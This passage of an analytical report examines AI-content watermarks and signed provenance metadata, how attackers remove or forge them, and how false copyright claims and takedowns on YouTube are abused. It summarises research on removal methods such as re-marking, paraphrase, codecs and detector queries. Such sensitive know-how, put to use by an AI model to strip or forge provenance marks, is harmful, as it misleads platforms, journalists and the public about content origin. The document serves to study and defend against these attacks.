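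Bulychev and colleagues tried a simpler attack, putting a second watermark on top of the first. They tested eight watermarks against six second marks on two sets of images, for 96 combinations. With the most effective second mark for each scheme, the share of the first mark's bits read correctly fell by between 25% and 48%. Random guessing gets half the bits right, so a fall of 48% leaves the reading little better than chance. The attack also did less than half as much visible damage to the images as the strongest earlier attacks.

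To choose the best mark to add, an attacker has to know which mark a picture already carries, but Bulychev and colleagues trained a classifier that identified the scheme from the picture alone with 88% to 95% accuracy. The attacker also needs a working copy of a suitable watermarking program. Many are free, but a company can keep its own private. The eight marks tested did not include SynthID, and two of them were still detectable at least half the time after any single re-marking.

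General-purpose image models make watermarks even easier to remove. *Off-The-Shelf Image-to-Image Models Are All You Need To Defeat Image Protection Schemes* (2026) used one on pictures carrying Tree-Ring, a watermark that alters a picture's overall structure. The model removed more marks than UnMarker when neither method cropped the pictures. With mild cropping, UnMarker did better, leaving 18% of the marks detectable, compared with 56% for the general model.

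### Audio and text marks

Audio watermarks survive ordinary compression well but often fail after compression with a neural codec. Neural codecs, such as Encodec and DAC, rebuild the sound from a very compact code, which keeps what listeners notice but can lose a faint signal. *Latent Audio Watermarking for Robustness to Neural Codec Resynthesis* (2026) compared a new watermark, DeltaMark, with two established ones.

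| Processing | DeltaMark detected | AudioSeal detected | WavMark detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low-bitrate MP3 | 100% | 100% | 96.7% |
| Low-bitrate AAC | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| DAC, three settings | 96.5–99.5% | 55.2–91.0% | 0% |
| Another neural codec | 6.9% | 0% | 0% |

Training DeltaMark to survive one neural codec helped it against DAC but hardly at all against the last codec in the table. *Cross-Codec Robustness in Speech Watermarking* (2026) also found that AudioSeal and WavMark fail against most neural codecs, though in its tests WavMark survived DAC. The two studies may have used different settings. Watermarks trained against two carefully chosen codecs held up against the widest range of alterations, but detection never exceeded 90%, even against those two codecs.

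*NeuMark* (2026) found that speed changes, which defeated the older copyright matchers, were also difficult for every watermark tested, because the signal no longer matches the detector's timing. An uploader who speeds up an AI-generated song might therefore both weaken its watermark and escape some AI detectors.

*Vaporizer* (2026) may understate how easily SynthID's watermark can be removed from text. Its most effective attack, an automatic paraphrase, succeeded on only 14% of samples, but an attack counted as a success only if the text's score fell below 0.5. In Google's published design, unmarked text averages about 0.5, so even text with no trace of the watermark would meet that standard only about half the time. If *Vaporizer* used the same score, the paraphrase would probably defeat a real detector more than 14% of the time, because a real detector needs a higher threshold to avoid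 flagging human writing.

Other designers tie the mark to the meaning of a passage instead of its exact words. *PASA* (2026) reports that such a mark resists paraphrase better than older marks and can be detected with an AUC of 0.94 after aggressive word replacement. But a detector with a high AUC can still miss most of its targets at a strict threshold, as the pitch-shifted Suno songs showed. *VOW* (2026), which proposes a way for outsiders to verify a detector's result, makes the same point about AUC and claims reliable results only for fairly intact text.

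Paraphrasing is a particular problem when a watermark is meant to be used as evidence in court. *AI Watermark Evidence Fails Forensic Readiness* (2026) argues that a judge could hardly treat a paraphrase as destroyed evidence, because it keeps the original's meaning.

### Traces left by removal

A person who removes a watermark usually wants the picture to pass as ordinary, so the removal must also go unnoticed. Goonatilake and Ateniese trained detectors to recognise pictures that had gone through six removal tools. The detectors caught at least 99% of each tool's output, with thresholds set to flag about 1% of ordinary pictures. For five of the tools, the researchers also checked how many of 150 marked pictures met all the conditions an attacker would want.

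| Removal method | Mark gone | Close to the original | No trace found | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UnMarker | 150 | 150 | 0 | 0 |
| CtrlRegen+ | 96 | 150 | 0 | 0 |
| WatermarkAttacker | 1 | 150 | 0 | 0 |
| NFPA | 150 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Watermarks in the Sand | 150 | 64 | 1 | 1 |

Only one picture in 750 passed, but each detector had been trained on examples from the tool it was meant to detect, and a platform will not have examples from a tool that somebody keeps private. Platforms also routinely recompress pictures, which blurs the traces. After JPEG compression of varying strength, the detector for UnMarker caught 70% of that tool's output at the same threshold.

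A 1% false alarm rate is also high for a large platform. Suppose 1,000 of a million uploads have gone through a removal tool. The detector would catch about 990 of them and wrongly flag about 9,990 ordinary pictures, so only 9% of its flags would be right. Even a correct flag is little evidence that a picture is AI-generated, since the detectors were trained on pictures with and without watermarks. If someone put a journalist's real photograph through UnMarker, the detector would flag it just as it would flag a fake.

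Attackers can also adapt. Goonatilake and Ateniese altered the output of one tool until 99.97% of it got past an existing detector, although a newly trained detector caught it again. They also proved, under idealised assumptions, that a remover could leave no trace, though nobody has built such a remover. It would have to keep the picture's content and replace the remaining detail with a random sample of the detail an unmarked picture would have.

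### Why a public detector helps an attacker

An attacker with access to a watermark detector can test each change to a picture and stop at the smallest one that removes the watermark, while an attacker without access can't check whether a change worked. Early uploaders learned about YouTube's matcher through similar testing, from its response to each video. Enough test results can also reveal how the detector works, which may weaken the watermark on every other picture.

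*Provably Secure Diffusion Watermarking Against Removal Adversaries with Batched Detector Access* (Lee and Chang, 2026) demonstrated this on a published defence. Many image generators start with a grid of random numbers and gradually turn it into a picture. Some watermarks use a secret code to decide which of those numbers are positive and which are negative. The detector works backwards from the picture to estimate the numbers, then checks their signs against the code. Attackers can't read the code, but they know the detector checks signs, so they know to push each number towards the opposite sign.

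The published defence hid that direction by scrambling the numbers with a secret transformation, using the same one for every picture. Lee and Chang showed that an attacker who can send the detector many queries can reconstruct the transformation. Doing this once exposes every picture that carries the mark.

Their own scheme uses a new transformation for each picture and a long-term secret to hide it. They prove that, even with batches of queries, no efficient attacker can do noticeably better than someone who adds random noise √2 (about 1.41) times as large as the attacker's own change. The proof covers queries prepared in advance, but not a search in which each query depends on the last answer. It also offers little protection if random noise of that size can remove the mark.

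This doesn't contradict the impossibility proof, because Lee and Chang limit how much the attacker may change the picture. *Watermarks in the Sand* allows any change that preserves the picture's quality, and it says that a watermark might withstand an attacker restricted to small changes.

The issue became more pressing on 6 October 2026, when Google opened a SynthID detector to anyone who signs in. Rijo reports that Google sets daily limits and bans automated bulk checking. Lee and Chang note that an attacker can divide queries among many accounts, so such limits make the attack harder but don't prevent it. OpenAI, which also uses SynthID, has let developers check files automatically since July, according to its *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026). Keeping detectors private would make such attacks harder, but a newspaper would then have to ask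 the company that made the generator to check a picture.

### Putting a mark where it does not belong

A trivial AI edit can presumably discredit a real photograph by adding a watermark too, because SynthID marks pictures that an AI tool has edited as well as ones it has generated. A signed record can at least show that the edit was small.

Copying a mark takes more work, but may require only one marked picture. In *Towards Robust Content Watermarking Against Removal and Forgery Attacks*, Zhu, Wang and Gao (2026) tested a published attack that alters an ordinary picture until its estimated starting numbers resemble those of a single marked picture. For several existing schemes, the detector classified the forgeries as marked, separating them from ordinary pictures with an AUC of nearly 1.

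They also tested a removal attack by the same researchers, which lowered the AUCs of four schemes to below 0.1. Complete removal would give 0.5, because the detector could then only guess. An AUC below 0.1 means the attack overshot and made the pictures look less marked than pictures that never had a mark. Zhu and colleagues' defence exploits this by also checking for the opposite of the expected pattern.

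To resist forgery, one watermarking scheme makes the position and timing of the mark depend on what the picture shows. A pattern copied from a picture of a dog will then usually be in the wrong place for a picture of a street. The scheme did better than existing ones against three forgery attacks and three removal attacks. But its design assumes that the attacker doesn't know how it works. An attacker who knew might look for a marked picture with similar content to copy from.

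Re-watermarking a picture removes one mark and adds another. When Bulychev and colleagues used a different scheme for the second mark, they could always read its message perfectly. The last person to mark a picture can therefore claim to have made it, and the original mark may be too weak to disprove the claim. Lee and colleagues use a scheme that ties authorship to a picture's random starting point instead. They put the chance that a random attempt at a false claim would succeed at no more than 2^−50, or about one in a quadrillion, even for a JPEG copy.

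An unnamed developer has also published code that supposedly strips SynthID marks and adds them to ordinary photographs, according to AI Productivity's *Google Disputes Claim That Its SynthID AI Watermark Was Reverse-Engineered*. Google denies this.

Making a mark harder to remove can make it easier to misuse. If a detector needs only 70 of 100 bits to match, a mark can survive damage to 30 bits, but a forger can also get 30 wrong. A durable mark also stays on content after someone changes it. If a person alters a few words of a marked article to make it defamatory, the detector may still attribute the altered article to the company's model. If a real photograph acquires a false mark, the photographer will also find a durable one hard to remove.

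### How a signature vouches for a file

Signed metadata has the opposite trade-off, because changing even one pixel breaks the link between the record and the picture. Creating and checking a record takes five steps.

1. **Record.** The camera, editor or generator writes down what it did, for example that a certain model generated the picture at a certain time.
2. **Hash.** It computes a hash of the picture and adds it to the record.
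3. **Signature.** It computes *s* = Sign(private key, hash of the record). Only someone with the private key can produce *s*, but anyone with the matching public key can check it.
4. **Certificate.** An authority that checkers trust certifies who owns the public key. Without this step, a forger could create a new pair of keys and call it OpenAI's.
5. **Check.** The checking software recomputes both hashes, verifies the signature and confirms that the certificate comes from a trusted authority and that nobody has revoked it.

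OpenAI's *Content provenance*, a guide for developers, includes a sample result that lists OpenAI as the issuer, gives the model and time of generation, and marks the record "trusted".

With current methods, nobody can realistically work out a private signing key from its signatures. Removing the signed metadata is much easier, because a screenshot or a platform's re-encoding removes it even when nobody is trying to.

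Someone who wants a false record can steal a signing key or find a flaw that makes a genuine device sign something it shouldn't. If a camera can be tricked into signing a file it didn't capture, the file will pass every check because the key and certificate are real. An even simpler method is to photograph a high-quality print or screen. The record that the camera took a picture is accurate, but viewers may take it as proof that the scene was real.

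When the certificate authority learns of a stolen key, it can revoke the certificate. That stops new forgeries from passing verification, but it also casts doubt on genuine pictures signed with the same key. An independent timestamp can show that a picture was signed before the theft, but it doesn't help if the camera was flawed from the start.

### Using SynthID and Content Credentials together

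In May 2026, Google announced that it would add checks for both SynthID and Content Credentials to its search engine and Chrome (Google, 2026, *5 Takeaways from Google I/O 2026*). *Google expands AI content checks across Search & Chrome* (Tarre, 2026) reports that Google had by then put SynthID marks on more than 100 billion images and videos and 60,000 years of audio. OpenAI began using both methods on its images that month, added SynthID to audio in July, and extended the work to text in the EU in October.

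OpenAI describes the watermark on its help pages as a backup for when the more detailed signed record is lost. Checking both can also reveal that one is misleading, as when someone attaches a camera's signed record to a generated picture but leaves the watermark in place.

Combining signed metadata with a watermark is little better than using the watermark alone against someone who only wants to hide that AI made a picture, because they can easily delete the metadata. The metadata is more useful to people who want to prove where their work came from, such as a news agency with signed photographs.

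The public SynthID detector covers media from only four companies: Google, OpenAI, Nvidia and the South Korean firm Kakao. Google also named the voice generator ElevenLabs in its May announcement, but the detector's front page did not list it in October. Rijo notes that a file created before its maker adopted SynthID will also test negative.

Google says positive results on unmarked content are very rare, but the portal's documentation gives no error rates. People make about a million SynthID checks a day across Google's products. If the false positive rate were 0.1%, as in DeepMind's benchmark, a million checks of unmarked files would produce about 1,000 false positives.

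### Marks that nobody can restore

As long as a platform keeps its reference files, which uploaders can't alter, it can rerun an improved copyright matcher on old uploads and catch a sped-up song it missed before. It can also rerun a better watermark detector, which may find marks that editing only weakened, but not marks that an attacker removed completely. The detector also has nothing to find in pictures that OpenAI's tools made without SynthID before May 2026, or in anything from open models whose users never added a mark. A lost signed record can sometimes be recovered, but only if somebody kept a copy and the picture still contains enough information to find it. Rechecking old material the way a copyright matcher does would require the company behind the generator to have stored a fingerprint of each output when it was made.

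## Who has abused the power to make claims?

Thieves, extortionists and people with personal grudges have made false copyright claims on YouTube. One of the largest known frauds used Content ID, a tool that YouTube withholds from most users to prevent abuse. A stored reference file can catch a disguised song years after its upload, but it works just as well for a claimant who doesn't own the song.

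### Why false claims pay

Suppose a thief registers a guitarist's recording in Content ID. When the guitarist uploads a video of it, the system correctly recognises the recording and assigns the video's advertising money to the thief. If the guitarist does nothing for five days, the thief gets the money, according to Novaknown's *YouTube Pulled a Musician's Song on an AI Content Mill's Automated Claim* (2026). If the guitarist objects, the thief can release the claim and lose only the income from that video. The scheme is profitable as long as enough victims don't notice the claim or are afraid to dispute it.

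Many uploaders don't dare dispute a claim, because a dispute can end in a takedown notice and a penalty against the channel. The EFF describes a music reviewer who accepts every claim rather than spend months fighting, and so loses most or all of the direct income from the videos. Better matching also makes a false reference file more valuable to a thief, because the system will match it to sped-up copies as well.

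A takedown notice, by contrast, is a legal demand to remove a particular video, and anyone can send one through a public form on YouTube's site. According to YouTube's complaint in *YouTube, L.L.C. v. Christopher L. Brady* (2019), the company promptly removes the video and, unless the user formally contests the notice, gives the channel a "strike". It generally closes accounts that collect more than two strikes. The sender gets no advertising money, so a false notice is useful mainly to someone who wants the video gone or can charge for bringing it back.

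### $23 million from other people's songs

Jose Teran and Webster Batista set up a company called MediaMuv to steal music royalties. According to *MediaMuv L.L.C. Principal Guilty of Stealing Millions in Music Royalties* (U.S. Attorney's Office, District of Arizona, 2023), Teran admitted that they had falsely claimed to own more than 50,000 song titles, and they received about $23.4 million over almost four years. That is an average of less than $470 per title. Popular songs probably brought in most of the money, so many owners would have lost too little to justify hiring a lawyer.

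MediaMuv had no Content ID access of its own, so it worked through a trusted third-party company that did, according to TorrentFreak's *‘Lead’ YouTube Content ID Scammer Sentenced to 46 Months in Prison*. TorrentFreak's *Man Pleads Guilty to $23m YouTube Content ID Scam* reports that the two men used forged documents to convince YouTube and an intermediary that they owned the music. After that, the matcher's accuracy helped them. One YouTube user complained that the system identified people's uploads of their own songs as MediaMuv's.

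Such complaints appeared on YouTube's support forums as early as 2017, and one drew more than 150 replies, according to TorrentFreak's *U.S. Indicts Two Men* (2021). A federal grand jury indicted Teran and Batista in November 2021, and both later pleaded guilty. Teran received 70 months in prison and Batista 46. According to TorrentFreak's *YouTube Copyright ID Scammers Must Pay Artists $3.3m Restitution*, hundreds of artists came forward, and the court ordered the men to pay $3.3 million in restitution. That is about 14% of what they took.

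The sentences were severe, but they followed years of complaints and an investigation by the criminal branch of the US tax authority. Prosecutors are unlikely to put that much work into a claimant who takes a few hundred dollars.

### One claimant in 81 of 417 wrong claims

The audit of Content ID also found a concentration of suspicious claims. LatinAutorPerf appeared in 81 of the 417 claims (19.4%) on classical recordings that nobody should have claimed. The next most frequent claimant, UMPG Publishing, appeared in 40. Two apparently affiliated claimants, LatinAutor and UBEM, appeared only in claims that also named LatinAutorPerf.

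Arnórsson and colleagues write that LatinAutorPerf systematically claims rights over compositions it neither owns nor represents. They call this consistent with copyfraud, the false assertion of copyright over works that are in the public domain or that the claimant doesn't control. They reason that ordinary data errors would be spread across many claimants, while deliberate or negligent misrepresentation would be concentrated among a few. They also cite complaints about LatinAutorPerf from creators on Reddit.

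This test can't distinguish negligence from fraud. An organisation that manages a large catalogue with bad composer data would also appear in many wrong claims, and either cause could explain the Haydn piece listed as Bartók's. The audit's account of these claims includes no response from LatinAutorPerf. About four-fifths of the wrong claims didn't name LatinAutorPerf, so removing it from the system would not have prevented most of them.

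### Takedown notices as threats

In January 2019, Christopher Brady of Omaha sent YouTube false takedown notices against two Minecraft video makers known online as Kenzo and ObbyRaidz. Brady certified under penalty of perjury that he was authorised to act for the copyright owner, and he linked to other copies of the videos as proof that he had made them. YouTube removed the videos and gave both channels strikes.

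According to YouTube's complaint, Brady then offered to cancel ObbyRaidz's strikes for $150 through PayPal or $75 in bitcoin, and threatened a third strike if ObbyRaidz didn't pay. He asked Kenzo for $300 or $200. YouTube discovered the scheme only after both victims had publicised it.

That summer, Brady sent four more notices against a user called Cxlvxn, with whom he appeared to be in an online dispute. Anyone who formally contests a takedown notice has to supply a name, address and phone number, which YouTube forwards to the sender. Cxlvxn contested the notices on 4 July. Six days later, he said he had been the victim of "swatting", a false emergency call made to send armed police to someone's address. YouTube alleged that Brady appeared to be responsible, but the case ended in a settlement, so no court decided whether he was.

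YouTube traced at least 15 online identities to Brady. It sued him in August 2019 under section 512(f) of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which allows damages for knowingly false notices. That October, he admitted sending dozens of false notices, apologised and agreed to pay $25,000, according to Tubefilter (2019).

Few false claimants face even that much. Techdirt's *YouTube Sues Guy Who Tried To Extort People Through Bogus DMCA Takedowns* (2019) observed that courts never seem to award anything for bogus takedowns, so filing one is a free way to censor people. A victim asked for $150 would have little reason to pay for a lawsuit, and YouTube could afford one only because of its size.

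### A folk song taken down in October 2026

Samantha Shokin, a writer and musician, recorded a 50-second version of the Bulgarian folk song "Bre Petrunko" during the pandemic. Her YouTube video of it had about 125,000 views when it disappeared in October 2026, after Media Nov Records told YouTube that it owned the copyright. Gault (2026) reported in the 404 Media article *How an AI Content Mill Put a Real Musician Through Copyright Hell* that Media Nov was running 500 channels full of AI-made material. The company says on its website that it has existed since 1996, but Novaknown found that it was incorporated on 10 October 2025, according to the Irish company register.

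Media Nov used a removal request, not a Content ID claim, so Shokin lost the video itself and received a strike. She formally contested the removal twice. YouTube rejected both attempts, saying it was unclear whether she had a valid reason, and told her to contact the copyright holder. Media Nov didn't answer her emails.

Media Nov answered 404 Media, then asked Shokin for her original audio files and other proof of ownership, and withdrew its removal request minutes later, according to TechSpot's *AI music company claims copyright over musician's own recording* (2026). It said it withdrew the request because the video had received no views or revenue. YouTube restored the video about 24 hours later. Media Nov asked Shokin for far more evidence than it had offered publicly for its own claim.

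Media Nov may have been careless rather than dishonest. It said it held certain rights in the music and mentioned the composer Philip Koutev, who popularised an arrangement of the song in 1963. An arrangement can be under copyright even if the original tune isn't. But Media Nov never said which work in its catalogue had led to the request.

A sample could also explain the mistake. The company Loopmasters had unknowingly sold Shokin's voice in a pack of samples, and DJs had used it in dozens of tracks. If Media Nov's catalogue included one of those tracks, matching software could have matched it to Shokin's original. YouTube describes a similar error in Content ID, where a partner supplies a song with a beat that the partner has licensed but doesn't own exclusively. Nobody has confirmed that a sample caused the mistake in Shokin's case.

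### Does restricting access prevent abuse?

YouTube guards against false claims mainly by restricting its most powerful tools, so few organisations have access to Content ID. It argues that wider access would be dangerous because a bad reference file can affect thousands of videos, while a bad takedown notice affects only one or a few.

It supports this with figures on how its staff judged removal requests from July to December 2023. Anyone can use the public web form, but access to the other two tools is limited.

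| Tool | Judged abusive | Invalid for other reasons | Video removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public web form | 6.17% | 6.48% | 86.30% |
| Copyright Match Tool | 0.96% | 4.04% | 94.93% |
| Enterprise web form | 0.00% | 1.34% | 98.60% |

Attempted abuse was more than ten times as common on the public form as across all the other removal tools. The problem has persisted. *YouTube Processes 4 Million Content ID Claims Per Day, Transparency Report Reveals*, from TorrentFreak, reports that reviewers judged 8.6% of requests through the form abusive in the first half of 2021. Novaknown puts the 2025 figure at more than 6%.

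These figures are good evidence that an open form attracts more abuse, but they provide little evidence about fraud within Content ID. They cover requests to remove videos, while MediaMuv made its money from claims that left videos up and diverted their income. The figures also include only the false requests that reviewers caught. YouTube accepted Brady's notices, so they would presumably have counted as ordinary removals until his victims spoke out.

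Restricting access also leaves many small labels and independent artists unprotected or dependent on intermediaries. False claimants can gain access through those intermediaries, as MediaMuv did, because YouTube vets the intermediaries but relies on them to vet their customers.

Someone used the Content ID access of a distributor called Vydia to make claims on videos by Murphy Campbell, a folk singer from North Carolina, according to Music Business Worldwide's *A folk musician had her voice cloned by AI* (2026). The songs were in the public domain, and one of them, "In the Pines", dates back to at least the 1870s. YouTube told Campbell that she was now sharing her revenue with the music's copyright owners.

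Vydia released the claims and banned the user, according to Daily AI News' *A folk musician became a target for AI fakes*, a repost of a report by The Verge. A Vydia spokesperson said that 0.02% of its more than 6 million claims were found invalid. That is about 1,200 claims, and the true number of invalid claims could be much higher if most victims never objected.

Arnórsson and colleagues conclude that YouTube's checks are too weak to deter abuse even though access is restricted, and that simply admitting more people could lead to more fraud. Their suggestions include auditing the intermediaries and separating detection from enforcement. Small rights holders could then search for copies of their work, but they would have to pass stricter checks before they could block a video or take its income. Platforms, rights holders or users would have to pay for both measures.

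### Assertions about AI

False claims become a problem when a platform acts on someone's word, for example that a song is AI-generated or that a video is a fake of the person reporting it. If a rival could get a song kept out of Deezer's recommendations just by reporting it as AI-generated, a musician who hadn't used AI could lose listeners and income. A watermark detector checks the file itself instead of relying on anyone's word about where it came from, although a forged mark can cause a false result.

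YouTube's experience suggests who would make such reports. YouTube says the common abusers of its web form include competitors, impersonators, people trying to protect their reputations, and "backdaters", who pretend to have created something first. It also mentions political actors who try to censor speech. All of them could have reasons to call a genuine recording fake or to claim that an AI-generated picture is their own.

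A platform that removes content or cuts off income in response to such reports would need to check who makes them, ask for evidence and penalise false reports. None of these measures would be enough alone. Identity checks would have made it harder for Brady to use 15 identities, but YouTube users were already naming MediaMuv in complaints four years before the indictment.

Evidence can be false or misleading too. Brady supplied links and MediaMuv used forged documents. Even a real registration may not establish much. The complaint in *Underwood v. Coallier* (2025) alleges that Julien Coallier registered a copyright in 2012 for "translations" of Shakespeare's plays, then sent YouTube takedown notices in 2024 over videos of Shakespeare performances. A platform could ask someone making a claim about AI for earlier drafts or the original recording, but a false claimant might use AI to produce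 those.

Penalties also have to reach people who don't bother to check their claims. Section 512(f) applies only to someone who knowingly misrepresents the facts, so it is little threat to a company that lets software send notices unsupervised. Alfred Steiner, a copyright lawyer quoted by Novaknown, suspects that Media Nov works this way. Suspending claimants after repeated errors would not require proof of intent, but it would work only if they couldn't return under another name.

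### The TAKE IT DOWN Act

The TAKE IT DOWN Act, a recent US law, goes much further in favouring fast removal. It prohibits publishing intimate images of people without their consent, whether the images are real or AI-generated. Since 19 May 2026, platforms have had to remove such an image and its duplicates within 48 hours of a valid request. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces this duty, and platforms face civil penalties of $53,088 per violation, according to the law firm Orrick's *Nonconsensual Intimate Images Online* (2026).

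A platform that removes too much faces much less risk. The Act protects it from liability for removing a lawful image in good faith if the image reasonably appeared to fall under the law, according to the law firm WilmerHale's *The TAKE IT DOWN Act Goes Live* (2026). Suppose a platform thinks a request to remove an intimate image has only a 5% chance of being valid. If every wrongful refusal brought the full penalty, refusing would have an expected cost of 0.05 × $53,088, or about $2,650. The FTC won't pursue every mistake, but few posts earn enough to justify even a small chance of a penalty.

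The Act also lacks some of the safeguards in copyright law, which are themselves weak. According to Techdirt's *Hey Platforms*, the Act doesn't require platforms to let the person who posted an image appeal, and it sets no penalty for bad-faith requests. The article warns that this will lead to widespread abuse and notes that President Trump vowed to use the law against unflattering speech about him.

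Some false requests should be easier to recognise than false music claims. A reviewer can see that a clip of a political speech isn't an intimate image, but can't tell who owns a song by listening to it. Consent is harder to judge. The law firm ZwillGen points out that a person may say that they never consented, that they withdrew consent or that they agreed only to a narrower use, and that the Act gives platforms little guidance on what evidence to consider. Proving that AI made the picture wouldn't settle the question, because the Act covers both real and generated images.

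There is also a strong argument for acting quickly. *What does it take to get non-consensual nudity removed online* (Hindi, 2026) describes research in which X removed AI-generated nude images far faster when people reported them under copyright law than under X's own policy. Requiring every victim to prove their case first would leave harmful images online for longer. A platform could instead remove an image immediately, check the request afterwards, and restore the image if the request was false.

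No public count of false requests under the Act seems to exist yet. The FTC's *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026) invites victims to report platforms that miss the deadline, so the complaints will cover images left up but not images wrongly taken down. Techdirt's article asks platforms to publish how many requests they reject and how many removals they reverse. Reversals would probably undercount wrongful removals, as successful disputes do for Content ID, especially on platforms that offer no appeal.

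## What happens when someone disputes a match?

When an uploader disputes a Content ID claim, the claimant decides whether the claim was right, and decides again if the uploader appeals. YouTube doesn't rule on who owns the music, and a court gets involved only if neither side backs down. Uploaders who dispute a claim usually win, but very few do so. When a platform labels a post as AI-made, the person who posted it often has no way to appeal.

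### From dispute to lawsuit

Content ID can claim a wedding video even if the videographer has paid for a licence to use the song, because the matcher has no record of the licence. YouTube's *Dispute a Content ID claim* gives three examples of valid reasons to dispute a claim: having the necessary rights, relying on a copyright exception such as fair use, and believing that the match was a mistake. Once the videographer files a dispute, the claimant has 30 days to release the claim, reject the dispute or ask YouTube to remove the video.

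If the claimant rejects the dispute, the videographer can appeal, and the claimant has seven days to answer. To maintain the claim, the claimant must now file a formal removal request. If YouTube accepts it, the video comes down and the channel gets a strike. The videographer can respond with a counter notification, a legal statement that includes contact details and accepts the authority of a US federal court. The claimant then has to sue to keep the video down. AWAL's *What to Do When You Receive a Message*, a guide for the music company's clients, says those clients have 10 days to supply legal proof.

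| Stage | Who decides | Time to respond | If the claimant does nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dispute | Claimant | 30 days | Claim expires |
| Appeal | Claimant | 7 days | Claim expires |
| Counter notification | YouTube checks it, then a court if the claimant sues | About 10 days | Video returns |

Claimants used to have another 30 days to respond to an appeal, so an uploader could wait 60 days for responses to a dispute and then an appeal, according to Tubefilter's *YouTube cuts Content ID appeal period from 30 days to seven*. If a claim blocks the video, the uploader can now skip the dispute and appeal right away. This is quicker but riskier, because a claimant who rejects an appeal can immediately request the video's removal.

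YouTube argues that claimants review appeals more carefully than disputes, because rejecting an appeal means taking a legal step. But that step carries little legal risk for a careless claimant. According to EFF, a US appeals court ruled in *Lenz v. Universal* that a rights holder must consider fair use before sending a removal request, but isn't liable if it sincerely believes the use was unlawful, even if that belief is unreasonable.

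Claimants may have a stronger financial reason to back down. Most of them want the advertising income, and a removed video earns nothing. AWAL tells its clients that after an appeal they can keep earning from the video only if the uploader cancels the appeal. Otherwise they must either release the claim or take the video down. That choice may help explain why uploaders won 75% of appeals in 2025, compared with about 67% of disputes. Uploaders who persist after a rejection probably also have better cases than most.

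The claimant can keep the income only by scheduling the removal for seven days later. An uploader who gives up within that week avoids the strike, and the claim stays in place. This tactic works best against people who can't risk a strike, whether or not they are right.

Some uploaders can't use every stage of the dispute process. *Copyright Gossip* (Kaye and Gray, 2021) quotes a YouTube policy saying that the company's contracts with certain music companies may make appeals and counter notifications unavailable. YouTube can also reject a counter notification, as it did twice with Samantha Shokin's folk song. In 2017, YouTube was much more likely to turn away an uploader than a claimant. According to EFF, it rejected or questioned removal requests for about 300,000 of 7 million videos, or 4%, but rejected two-thirds of counter notifications. These figures are old, and many of the rejected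 counter notifications may have lacked required information.

### What a delay costs the uploader

While a dispute is open, YouTube holds the video's advertising revenue and later pays it to whoever wins. According to YouTube's *Monetization during Content ID disputes*, if the uploader disputes a claim within five days, YouTube holds everything the video has earned since the claim. If the uploader disputes it later, YouTube holds only what the video earns from the date of the dispute.

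Suppose a video earns $100 a day for the first ten days after the claim and $10 a day after that. If the uploader disputes the claim on day 3 and wins, they get all of the money. If they spend ten days working out the rules and dispute the claim on day 11, the claimant keeps the first $1,000, and the uploader gets only about $300 if they win a month later.

Holding revenue also doesn't help an uploader whose video is blocked. YouTube's *Learn about copyright claims* says that a Short (a vertical video) of one to three minutes stays blocked while it has an active claim, even if the copyright owner chose to earn money from it rather than block it. A Short about a football match may return after most of its audience has lost interest.

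### Why so few people object

In 2025, uploaders disputed 0.51% of Content ID claims but challenged 9.9% of removals made through the public web form, according to TorrentFreak. One likely reason is that false requests are more common on the web form. Another is that a removal takes down the whole video, while most Content ID claims leave it up.

Fear of strikes may also contribute. A Content ID claim doesn't come with a strike, but disputing it can lead to one, whereas someone whose video YouTube has removed already has a strike and may clear it by objecting. These figures can't show how much each reason matters, but they show that the dispute rate depends on more than how often claims are wrong.

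Creators often mention this fear. EFF spoke to Chris Person, who had to rebuild the channel for a popular series of video game clips after losing a job at the website Kotaku, and would do anything to avoid rebuilding it again. A channel that took years to build is worth far more than the income from one video, so accepting a wrong claim can be sensible.

Uncertainty about the rules can deter even experts from pursuing a dispute. In January 2020, New York University's law school posted a panel discussion on how courts compare songs, and Content ID flagged the excerpts the speakers had played. The school's copyright specialists were sure the video was lawful. But according to EFF, they couldn't find out whether the school would lose its channel if its dispute failed, so they held off. They never got an answer, and the claims eventually disappeared without explanation.

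Studies of creators find the same complaints. Kaye and Gray searched YouTube for terms such as "copyright strike" and analysed 144 English-language videos from 2017 to 2019. In 24 videos, the creator said disputing a claim was pointless because the claimant judges the dispute, and in 25 the creator complained of a lack of due process. These figures don't show how common the complaints are among uploaders in general, because people with a grievance are more likely to make such videos. One creator was surprised at how easy it had been to resolve a claim.

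Twelve of the videos recommended editing out the claimed material, whether or not the claim was valid. YouTube provides tools for muting or replacing a song, and a successful edit removes the claim. An uploader who cuts a lawful clip to remove a wrong claim therefore never appears in the dispute figures.

*Copyright callouts and the promise of creator-driven platform governance* (Hallinan, Reynolds and Rothenstein, 2024) examines 135 videos from 2019 to 2023 in which creators complained about copyright enforcement. In 46 of them, creators complained about the appeal system. Some worried about the privacy risks of contesting a claim. In 68 videos, creators discussed going public as an alternative, and some had seen YouTube reverse a decision after a public complaint. But going public favours people who already have a large audience or can get a journalist's attention.

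Manual claims came up in 67 of these videos and automated claims in only 34, although software makes nearly all claims. This is probably because many of the complaints were about people using copyright claims to harass or silence someone. An automated claim that diverts a few dollars is less likely to prompt a video, so studying complaints probably misses many small errors.

Interviews can reach people who never complained in public. For *We Learn Through Mistakes*, Dergacheva and Katzenbach (2023) interviewed 14 artists in EU countries in 2022, mostly visual artists who promoted their work on Instagram and other platforms. Nine had lost a post to copyright enforcement or knew someone who had. They generally found appeals difficult and opaque, and often got no reply. One artist stopped expecting replies after reading that it wouldn't make sense for platforms to pay people to answer.

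Some people had reasons other than fear or frustration for not appealing. A Bulgarian artist whose lip-sync video disappeared didn't appeal because the song belonged to someone else, and called the decision "stupid, but fair". Other artists avoided trouble by using only music that Instagram had approved, or by not posting certain work. Dispute counts leave out the lawful videos that people decided not to post.

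*Copyright's Chilling Tale of Content Moderation* (Fiesler and Zacher, 2021) used a much larger sample of 2,376 people, surveyed in 2017 and recruited through an organisation for fan creators. Authors Alliance's summary of the survey, *The Missing Stakeholder of DMCA 512* (2020), points to improper takedowns and chilling effects, where people hold back lawful work because they expect trouble. Fan creators probably face more copyright problems than most uploaders because they reuse existing characters and clips.

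YouTube said in its first transparency report that its dispute process "provides real recourse". Most people who use the process win, but that doesn't show whether others with equally good cases feel able to object. None of these studies measures what share of wrong claims go undisputed, though they give several reasons to think it is large.

### Is there a backlog?

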